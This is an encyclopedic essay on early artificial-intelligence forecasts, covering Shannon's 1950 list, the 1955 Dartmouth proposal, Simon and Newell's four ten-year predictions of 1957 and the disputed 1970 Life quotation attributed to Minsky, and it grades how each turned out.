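# Early AI forecasts and how they turned out: the AI Impacts record, Simon and Newell, and the Minsky quotation in Life

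## The Dartmouth proposal and the first lists of what machines would do

Early forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements made between about 1950 and the early 1970s about what machines would soon be able to do. Most of the famous ones came from founders of the field, or were later attributed to them. Some concern single tasks such as chess or translation, while others concern human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work an ordinary adult can do. Critics still quote a handful of these statements as proof that the field overpromises, usually to suggest that people should put less trust in present-day forecasts.

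AI Impacts, a research group with Katja Grace as a lead author, has collected much of the record of early AI forecasts. Its reference pages include a list of early statements and an edited dataset of public predictions. Luke Muehlhauser used that data in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether past over-optimism should change its own expectations. Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced many published predictions to their original sources to read them in context. He placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions of those years. He presented these as his own impressions and wondered whether others would form the same ones from similar sources.

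### What a forecast needs before anyone can grade it

Resolving a forecast means judging whether it came true, which requires a stated event, a deadline and some way to decide whether the event happened. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years comes close to meeting all three requirements, since chess has a recognised champion and the deadline is clear.

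Much of what people quote from the period is a research aim or a list of possible developments rather than a forecast. A research aim commits its author to trying something, so failure to reach it by a given year proves the author wrong only if the author named that year. A list of possible developments commits its author to even less, because an item that has not happened yet may still happen.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, define predictions more broadly. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI, including scenarios (if these conditions hold, this will follow) and plans (if someone carries out this scheme, it will reach its goal). Where a text contains no explicit falsifiable statement, they recommend extracting the most reasonable one, and they warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim or understating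 one's own. This makes it possible to assess documents that give no dates, but whoever extracts the statement partly decides which claims the original author is judged on.

### Shannon's eight possibilities

AI Impacts describes its page *Early Views of AI* (2014, last updated in January 2021) as an incomplete list of early works. The page has two entries. One reproduces a list from a 1950 paper on computer chess by Claude Shannon, the mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who founded information theory. The other summarises the research topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. AI Impacts does not say which items came about.

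Shannon called his eight items "possible developments in the immediate future". The table gives rough dates for each, listing both the first demonstration and a later, fuller version when the two were far apart in time.

| Shannon's item | What came about | Roughly when |
|---|---|---|
| Designing filters and equalizers | Engineers computed filters by program; Bell Laboratories built equalizers that adjusted themselves | 1950s and 1960s |
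| Designing relay and switching circuits | Shannon and Edward Moore built a machine that checked and simplified small relay circuits; commercial programs for designing logic circuits followed | 1953; 1980s |
| Routing telephone calls by individual circumstances | AT&T began to vary long-distance routes by time of day, then call by call | 1984; 1991 |
| Symbolic mathematics | Programs differentiated formulas, then solved integrals from first-year calculus | 1953; 1961 |
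| Translating between languages | Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a few dozen Russian sentences; usable general translation came much later | 1954; 2000s |
| Strategic decisions in simplified military operations | The RAND Corporation built war games in which programs could play the commanders | 1980s |
| Orchestrating a melody | A computer selected the notes of a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*; software for scoring a given tune came decades later | 1956; 1990s or after |
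| Logical deduction | Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's logic theory machine proved theorems in propositional logic | 1956 |

All eight predicted capabilities arrived, and by a lenient standard most of them existed within about a decade. In a 1967 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Marvin Minsky listed machines that handled non-numerical mathematics among things that already existed.

Shannon's prediction about translation is the hard one to grade. If the 1954 demonstration counts, he was right within four years. But in 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect, and the government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. By the committee's standard, machine translation was half a century away. Shannon specified neither the quality of the translation nor the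 length of the "immediate future", so we cannot tell from his text which standard to apply.

Nothing on Shannon's 1950 list amounts to human-level AI. He made a much larger claim later. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes him from 1961 as confidently expecting something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. That forecast failed on any ordinary reading. The 1950 list was more careful, and it has aged well mainly because it names separate, fairly narrow tasks.

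### The proposal of 1955

The second entry on the AI Impacts page comes from the document that gave the field its name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal, dated 31 August 1955, requested $13,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation to bring ten men to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months the following summer. John McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, and Minsky held a junior fellowship at Harvard. Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Shannon.

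The proposal's first paragraph contains a conjecture, an aim and an expectation, which retellings tend to merge. The conjecture is that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. It includes no date and no estimate of how long the description would take. The aim is to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The expectation is that a carefully selected group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" in one or more of these problems.

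The Dartmouth proposal then lists seven research topics: automatic computers, programming a computer to use a language, neuron nets, the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstractions, and randomness and creativity. The section on the size of a calculation calls for a way to measure a method's efficiency, because trying every possible answer in turn takes too long. The problem in neuron nets was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and the proposal reports partial results.

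AI Impacts describes the topic of automatic computers as more an application of AI than an aspect of the problem, since a task that can be described precisely can be automated. It does not discuss the most contestable sentence in the proposal. In that sentence, McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might lack the speed and memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but asserted that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

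In their individual statements, the organisers were modest about how soon they would get results. Shannon wanted to start with simple model environments and brains and work up gradually towards activities such as proving theorems or writing music. McCarthy proposed to look for an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as people do in English. Rochester wanted to build a machine that showed originality, either by copying whatever the brain does or by writing programs for a class of problems that demand originality. He thought either method would probably succeed in the end, but wrote that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". He would not predict how far his own work would have got by the next summer.

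The Dartmouth proposal's expectation of a significant advance has a usable deadline, the end of the summer of 1956, but lacks two other conditions for resolution. The proposal does not define what would count as significant, and it does not name a judge. The expectation also applies only if the group worked on the problem together.

### What happened in the summer of 1956

That condition was not met. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written in October 2006, McCarthy recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money. He thought it mattered more that the participants had their own research agendas and would not be "much deflected from them". They came at different times and stayed for different periods. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machine learning, were there throughout.

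Newell and Simon, who visited Dartmouth for a few days, presented the most impressive result, the logic theory machine. They compared its output with records of students working on the same kind of symbol manipulation. By most standards the machine was a significant advance on problems then reserved for humans, but they had brought it with them rather than developing it through the summer's collaboration.

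Other work did start there. Minsky described a program for proving theorems in plane geometry that would try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram, which greatly reduces the search. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter built the prover with McCarthy as a consultant. McCarthy was dissatisfied with the programming language Gelernter developed for it, so in 1958 he proposed Lisp, which became a standard language of AI research. McCarthy also thought of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, after hearing Alex Bernstein of IBM present an unfinished chess program.

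A generous grader could call all this a significant advance, but a strict one could object that none of the four stated problems was much closer to being solved in September than in June. McCarthy thought the workshop's main product was the concept of AI as a branch of science. According to notes published by AAAI (2006), the field's American professional association, on a talk he gave at a symposium in July 2006, he thought the workshop's symbolic role had mattered more than its specific results, and he had not expected that.

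### The proposal as a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues classify the proposal as a plan, resting on expert judgement and on an unstated comparison with the organisers' earlier successes. They tried to judge it by what a reader could have known in 1955, and they rate it highly. The organisers had built or designed working machines, so they knew from experience what computers could and could not do. They had split the problem into parts, and they knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, that everyday language differs from formal language, and that a machine might have to work with unreliable components.

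The same assessment tentatively explains why such people might have been confident. They had long taken complicated problems, built simple models of them and got useful results, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort. Computers already performed calculations that people regarded as highly skilled work. Nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that abstract reasoning is often easier for machines than the perception and movement a small child manages without effort. People in 1955 had little reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be far harder for a machine than doing difficult mathematics.

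There were reasons for doubt even then. Philosophers had spent centuries describing how complicated the mind is, and formal models might have succeeded on the easiest problems first. Rochester's IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who believed such machines were nearly adequate had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

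The proposal's claim that machine capacity was not the main obstacle looks like its clearest technical mistake. Deep neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress, had existed since the 1970s, and Mitchell attributes their success from around 2010 to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Programming ideas also mattered, as the proposal said they would.

Armstrong and colleagues instead attribute the error to how the Dartmouth group handled concepts. The group understood notions such as abstraction informally and could capture some of that understanding in a formal model. It seems to have concluded that it could capture all of it. Because the words were familiar, the group underestimated the task. On this basis, Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions "very wrong" and add that nobody had completed the tasks "even today".

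That verdict dates from 2014 and needs correcting. Language models have since come to use language fluently and to solve problems that previously only human experts could solve. They learned to do this by training on very large bodies of text, without anyone first writing down a precise description of how people speak or reason. The conjecture therefore has not been refuted, but the most successful systems took a route closer to the proposal's paragraph on neuron nets.

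Armstrong and colleagues also write that the tasks proved much harder to accomplish than the proposal claimed, but the proposal forecast only an advance on one or more of them and gave no date for accomplishing any. Their criticism is persuasive about the organisers' assumptions but too harsh as a judgment of the written forecast.

A reader who commented on *AI prediction case study 1* (2013), a forum version of the same analysis by the same three authors, suggested that the proposal, with its stated scope, staff and schedule, is more like an estimate for an ambitious research project than a long-range forecast. Such estimates often go wrong because planners fit the work to the deadline and budget they expect to get. The comparison seems right, and it would explain why the proposal is exact about salaries but vague about results.

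### What people later took Dartmouth to have promised

At the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, McCarthy told *The Independent* that he had hoped the meeting would make "a substantial dent in the problem of human-level AI" (Bradbury 2006, *It's a no-brainer*). He said it had not, mainly because AI was "a lot harder to develop than was anticipated". A shorter version of the remark now circulates, which Mitchell gives as "AI was harder than we thought", citing a 2013 book.

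The remark is good evidence that McCarthy was disappointed, but weaker evidence of what the four men forecast. The proposal does not use the phrase "human-level AI", and after fifty years McCarthy may have remembered the hope as greater than it was. Armstrong and colleagues warn about this problem and advise readers to rely on the prediction as its author wrote it at the time.

Later accounts go further than the proposal. Bradbury opened his article by asking why there were no robot butlers fifty years after Dartmouth, but the proposal doesn't mention them. Muehlhauser cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That goal is far bolder, but it was for a different project eight years after the proposal, and the claim comes from a book Moravec published in 1988.

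Writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, Hertog attributes a sentence of Minsky's to McCarthy. He describes the plan to create a "thinking machine" and then quotes McCarthy as hoping to have a model of "such a machine" nearly ready for programming by the summer of 1956. The sentence is genuine, but in the proposal it closes Minsky's statement, and "such a machine" refers to one that would learn by trial and error and build up an internal model of its surroundings. Minsky hoped to have a design for it by that summer.

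## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions of 1957

Herbert Simon made his chess prediction and three others on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's journal printed the address early in 1958, so some writers date the predictions to that year. The chess programmer Hans Berliner remembered the year as 1956 in a memoir reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

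Allen Newell shares responsibility for the predictions, although people usually credit them to Simon alone and the text uses "I". In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) explain that Simon presented the paper but that its content was their joint work. As a precedent, they cite Genesis 27:22, in which Jacob impersonates his brother Esau and their father hears Jacob's voice but feels Esau's hands.

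Within ten years, they predicted:

- a computer would hold the world chess championship, "unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

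Some quotations cut the psychology prediction short. The economics blog Conversable Economist, for instance, ends it at "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost worthless because many psychological theories were already qualitative statements in 1957. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, gives the full wording from the printed address.

Simon added that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the closest the address comes to predicting human-level AI, and he gave no date for it. Muehlhauser finds the claim's meaning unclear but thinks that, read alongside the ten-year predictions, it sounds as though Simon expected highly general systems within a few decades.

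### The evidence they offered

Simon began by separating well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. People can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it by a known calculation. In an ill-structured problem, the goal may be vague, the important variables may be expressed in words, or no practical method of calculation may exist. He argued that most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured. Researchers had now begun to program computers to handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but do not guarantee one.

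His main example was the logic theory machine, better known as the Logic Theorist. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or a proved theorem that it could turn into the target by substituting other expressions for the variables. If that failed, it looked for a proved statement of the form "A implies B" where B matched the target, and then tried to prove A. It could also join two implications into a chain. Each step led to many possible next steps, so the program needed heuristics to choose which ones to try. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that in an early trial, Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each played the part of a subroutine.

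The Logic Theorist went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. That was impressive but weaker evidence for heuristics than it seemed, because the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without using heuristics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out Wang's result in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field he wrote for the RAND Corporation, where Newell had worked on the Logic Theorist.

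Simon's other examples were more modest. One program learned to tell the letter O from A, another designed small electric motors, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several could handle "the rudiments of chess". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that a judge whom Simon trusted had found aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few".

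These examples made it reasonable to believe that computers could do such things at all, but they gave no rate of improvement to support a ten-year estimate. Newell had been more cautious about chess in 1955. He described mechanisms that a chess program might use and, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, said they were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

### Bellman's objection

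Richard Bellman, the mathematician who introduced dynamic programming, replied in the same journal in 1958. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with mock advice for people who want to become prophets in their own time. He called it the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions."

Bellman also objected to Simon's statement that machines which think, learn and create already existed. He wrote that using those words about machines without carefully explaining them was "irresponsible". In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his complaint as three charges, that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They defended their use of the words, saying they meant by them "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

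That answer is clear, but their evidence didn't fully support it. The Logic Theorist searched for proofs, which is part of what a mathematician does, but it did little else that people call thinking. None of the four predictions depends on a definition of thinking, so the dispute over that word doesn't affect them.

### The chess champion

By the time of the address, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced board, and Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 had played two "passable amateur games". Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw then wrote their own program, which lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Simon later described a program that found difficult checkmating combinations, but it considered only attacks that kept the opponent in check, which leaves few replies to examine. Dreyfus accused him of giving the impression that the championship was nearly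 won. In December 1965, two years before the forecast was due, Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus was soon out of date on computer chess. Richard Greenblatt's chess program Mac Hack, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), entered human tournaments in 1967 and played at about the level of an ordinary club player. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that a machine had "effortlessly" beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. Papert denied that the field had stagnated and thought the accusations against Simon were outrageous.

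Papert was right about the progress, but it fell far short of Simon's forecast. On 14 November 1967 the world champion was Tigran Petrosian, and no program could have seriously challenged him. Berliner, a strong player who had read about the RAND program, recalled laughing at the prediction because the program's play was not close to even master level.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after the address. Monty Newborn, who had spent decades organising computer chess tournaments, called this "the end of the experiment" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013).

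The win did not clearly make Deep Blue "champion". Sullivan (1997) graded the four predictions that October in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to an internet mailing list. He counted the chess prediction as arguably met, but noted that no major chess organisation had put its title at stake in the match. Crocker (1997) objected on the same list that IBM had tuned the machine specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. He wrongly believed that the international chess federation recognised Kasparov as champion. Kasparov had broken with the federation in 1993, and its champion in 1997 was Anatoly Karpov.

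IBM retired Deep Blue after the match, so nobody could test Crocker's suspicion directly. A strict grader might prefer a later date, December 2006, when the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary commercial computer, beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the undisputed world champion. Few people would now question that the best programs are stronger than any human player.

Simon's clause about the rules doesn't rescue his prediction, because no computer in 1967 was good enough to win the world championship. Read literally, the clause releases him from his claim if machines are banned, and the championship is a contest between people. But the clause makes sense only as an allowance for a computer that was good enough to win and could not enter.

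Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted Deep Blue's win but not how it would happen. He wanted programs to use the strategies of human experts, whereas Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said "we play chess through sheer speed of calculation". This doesn't change how the prediction resolves, because it covered only the result. But Simon's reasoning deserves less credit, because in 1957 he had argued from progress in heuristics, and much of the eventual improvement came from faster hardware.

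### The important new theorem

By 1967 programs had proved many theorems, but only old or easy ones. The Logic Theorist found a shorter proof of one theorem in *Principia*, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the paper that Newell and Simon submitted with the program as a co-author. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program caused more excitement when it proved, without drawing any extra lines, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby thought that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof. Dreyfus found that historians credit it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

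Gelernter wrote in 1960 that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. In 1963 they were not doing so. Simon and Newell's theorem prediction was therefore unmet at its deadline, and graders disagree only about whether it has been met since.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem is important, and nobody had proved it before. But Appel and Haken devised the argument, which reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases. The computer assisted by checking cases that were too laborious to check by hand.

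The Robbins problem is a better candidate. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to settle the question for sixty years. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof. Sullivan considered this the closest match he could think of, but noted that the program had not discovered the theorem, because Robbins had already conjectured it. The result may also be unimportant outside its area of algebra.

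The results that AI helped to prove in autumn 2026 are clearly important. In November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The division of work is clearer in an October paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026), which refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal model at Anthropic produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. In 1976, by contrast, people had supplied the argument and the machine had helped.

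Someone could still object that people had posed these questions, so the machines proved the theorems but did not discover them. Simon used the word less strictly earlier in the address, when he described the Logic Theorist as able to "discover proofs", although its programmers had chosen the theorem in every case. Long proofs also often contain intermediate theorems that nobody had stated before. It seems fair to say that a computer arguably met the prediction in 1996, and that machines had clearly met it by the end of 2026.

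### Music and psychology

Simon and Newell sensibly made critics the judges of the music prediction, but they did not specify which critics, how many, or whether the critics should know that a computer had written the piece. Most listeners saw the ILLIAC's string quartet of 1956 as a curiosity. A more serious candidate came in 1962, when the composer Iannis Xenakis used an IBM 7090 to calculate the notes of several works. Critics have long taken Xenakis seriously, so on a generous reading the prediction came true five years early. But most people would call Xenakis the author, because he designed the rules, chose among the results and adapted them for performers.

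The same question arises for later programs that imitated Bach or Chopin well enough to deceive some audiences. Their programmers had given them the works of great composers, and critics who knew where the music came from often disliked it. In 1997, Sullivan could not name a case that clearly fulfilled the prediction and asked the other members of the list for one.

There is little doubt that the prediction about psychology had failed by 1967, although it concerned "most" theories and nobody has counted them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where the new approach could be expected to catch on, and found few papers on computer simulation in the 1960s. As late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's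 department, most of the younger psychologists declined to join in, although money was available.

Psychologists took up the idea of the mind as a computer more widely when personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. How far that fulfils the prediction depends on how loosely one reads "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". If any theory that describes memory in terms of storage and retrieval counts, such theories were plausibly a majority at some time in the 1980s. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) set a higher standard, under which a theory should predict how a person would perform on a given task and specify the processes and mechanisms involved. Most theories in psychology have probably never done that in the form of a program. According to Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001), Simon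 was sometimes disappointed in his last years to see his kind of psychology lose ground to neural-network models and then to neuroscience.

| Prediction | At the deadline, 14 November 1967 | First arguable fulfilment | Delay after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Failed; the best program was at club level | Deep Blue, May 1997 | 29½ years, or 39 if the loser must hold the undisputed title |
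| Important new theorem | Failed | Robbins problem, 1996; clear by autumn 2026 | 29 years, or 59 |
| Music that critics value | Disputable | Xenakis's computed works, 1962 | None on a generous reading; otherwise undecided |
| Psychological theories as programs | Failed | Perhaps the 1980s, on a loose reading | Undecided |

### Simon's later defence

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist writing about the Turing test, asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

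He also thought the error on chess was small. An encyclopedia note, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, reports that he said he was off by a factor of four, forty years instead of ten. Gobet gives the figures as thirty and ten, comparing the delay after the deadline with the original term. A factor of four is a modest error in predicting that a machine would ever beat the champion, which many people doubted in 1957, but a serious one for anybody who had to decide then what to fund or prepare for over the next decade.

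Simon also defended such predictions to Berliner, always telling him that they were important because they galvanised a field towards its goals. He would bring up Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. That may well be true of chess, which attracted programmers for forty years. But it does not explain the 1957 forecasts well, because Simon had introduced them as conclusions from recent developments and the speed of research. A date chosen to inspire people does not have to be accurate, so it is poor evidence of what its author thought likely.

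### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960 in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) explains that the essay appeared in a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the business school at Simon's university, and its subject was the economy of 1985. Simon included the essay in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, whose contents are listed on Bokus' page on *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems*.

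Many people quote the sentence from the book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Reprinting a forecast does not normally reset its deadline, so 1980 is the fairer date. The forecast failed by either date, since machines still could not clean a hotel room, look after a class of children or hold a sensible conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate the hype in some early forecasts, including this one. In the surrounding passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including manual work on rough ground, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

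Comparative advantage, though, depends on what each worker gives up by doing one job instead of another, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines are better at every job. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two ditches, while a person can process five invoices or dig one ditch. The machine is better at both jobs. But it gives up 50 invoices for each ditch it digs, while the person gives up only five, so a firm with a limited number of machines does best to put them on the invoices and let the person dig. Simon marked this distinction by beginning the sentence about "any work" with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people would keep, with "Economically".

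The context therefore doesn't weaken the technical claim, but it does correct the common assumption that Simon expected machines to take everybody's job by 1980. Many specialised machines, each doing one kind of work, however expensive, could also satisfy the claim, whereas human-level AI would require a single system with a person's range. Muehlhauser's doubt is reasonable to that extent. Even so, Simon listed flexible problem solving among human strengths, and machines that could do any work would have had to do that too.

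Langlois, an economist, thinks the predictions in the essay hold up remarkably well, and he has a good case on the division of labour. Computers took over routine, clearly structured work, and people kept the jobs that needed judgement or free movement. He explains this mainly by economics, since it pays to build machines that do one thing well. In 1980, however, people still did those jobs for the simpler reason that nobody could build a machine to do them at any price.

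## The 1970 Life quotation attributed to Minsky

On 20 November 1970, *Life*, a mass-circulation American weekly, published an even bolder forecast than Simon's. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed it to Marvin Minsky, who denied making it. In his article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California and asked AI researchers what would come next. The contents page of Life (1970) lists the article as *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, and some writers cite it by that title.

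### What Darrach wrote

Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

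Counting from publication, the machine of average intelligence was due between late 1973 and late 1978. The later stages have no exact dates, but on any ordinary reading of "a few months" they would have ended by about the end of 1979.

Darrach wrote that he checked this with other people in the field. Many thought Minsky's timetable might be "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years", which meant about 1985. He did not name these people or say how many he had asked. He wrote that they all agreed such a machine would come. But later in the article he mentioned computer experts who seriously doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the mind.

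Other parts of the article are more sober. Darrach reported that the robot understood about 100 words of written English, and that no program could learn by browsing through a book. Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not eat her little lamb. It would be odd, though not impossible, for Minsky to expect a machine to read Shakespeare within three years when he was just starting that project.

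Darrach also made his own forecast that the chess program Mac Hack, which then played at about club level, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. That forecast failed too, and it shows that he was willing to predict very fast progress without quoting anyone.

### The case against the quotation

Most of the evidence against the quotation comes from later histories and interviews, which Muehlhauser collected in 2016. Daniel Crevier reported in his 1993 history of AI that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a long rebuttal in which Minsky denied quotations that Darrach had attributed to him. In an interview published in *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998), a book about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

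The timing of Minsky's first denial makes it more credible. If Crevier is right, Minsky objected in 1970, when the forecast still had years left to come true, so he was not disowning a failed prediction. He may still have been embarrassed by how the forecast looked to his colleagues.

Bertram Raphael, one of the three men Darrach named as heads of the robot project, gave McCorduck a more damaging account. He said that Darrach had spent a lot of time with the group and won its trust, but that SRI was switching computer systems throughout his visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". The project's timetable fits his account, since SRI completed the first version of the robot late in 1969 and had replaced nearly everything except the vehicle by the end of 1971.

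If Raphael was right, Darrach invented his opening scene. In it, a scientist types an instruction for the robot to push a block off a platform. The robot sets off down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stops to look through each open door and finds the platform in the fourth room. It pushes a ramp against the platform, drives up the ramp and knocks the block off.

The robot did perform the platform task. SRI photographed it doing so on 7 October 1969, and Darrach could have learned about it from pictures or conversation. The trip down the corridor is much harder to believe. Crevier wrote that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". It probably travelled less than a kilometre in all the time it was in use, a distance it would have covered in under ten minutes at the speed Darrach gave.

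The article also contains smaller mistakes that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, as "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and gave Minsky's age as 42, although Minsky had turned 43 in August. The robot had no arm, but Darrach claimed that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, it could roam the moon for months without direction from Earth and decide for itself to lay plank bridges over crevices.

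The misspellings are weak evidence that Darrach misquoted Minsky, because a reporter who is careless with names may still write down roughly what people tell him. A made-up demonstration would be stronger evidence, because someone who invents a scene might also invent a quotation. The case against Darrach therefore depends heavily on Raphael's account.

### What remains uncertain

Raphael was not a neutral witness, since he had been Minsky's doctoral student and the article had exaggerated what Raphael's own project could do. Minsky had an obvious interest in denying the forecast. Raphael's complaints about imaginary quotations and quotations taken out of context also differ in an important way, because a quotation taken out of context still consists of words the speaker used. Minsky could have been describing what might happen under some condition that Darrach left out.

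Minsky's written rebuttal would be the best evidence, because it would show which words he disowned. Darrach quoted him on several other subjects, including the danger of losing control of computers, and McCorduck's description does not make clear whether Minsky rejected those remarks too. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anybody had a copy of the rebuttal, and none appears to have surfaced since.

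In the interview with Stork, Minsky described his view at the time as "realism" and summed it up with a remark by John McCarthy, that with really hard work an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser looked for earlier evidence of this view, and the earliest case he found of Minsky repeating the remark was from 1981. McCarthy himself gave a range of five to 500 years in 1977. He said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1978 he applied the same range to domestic robots. In undated lecture slides, he answered the question of when human-level AI will come with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

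Minsky may have remembered correctly, but both men could also have learned this caution from the disappointments of the 1970s. The range does not rule out the quotation, because four years from 1970 is 1974, which falls inside the period Darrach gave. Minsky might have said that an intelligent machine could come that soon or take centuries, and Darrach might have reported only the early date. This is a guess, but it would explain why the quotation contains figures and why Minsky was so angry about it.

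### Minsky's undisputed forecasts

Minsky made two other forecasts, both undisputed, that allow far more time than the one in *Life*. The table compares them with the disputed quotation and his later use of McCarthy's range, counting a generation as 25 to 30 years.

| Year | Forecast | When it fell due |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | No fixed date; Minsky, then 33, died in January 2016 |
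| 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 |
| 1970 (disputed) | A machine of average human intelligence in from three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1981 (quoting McCarthy) | A truly intelligent machine in four to 400 years | 1985 to 2381 |

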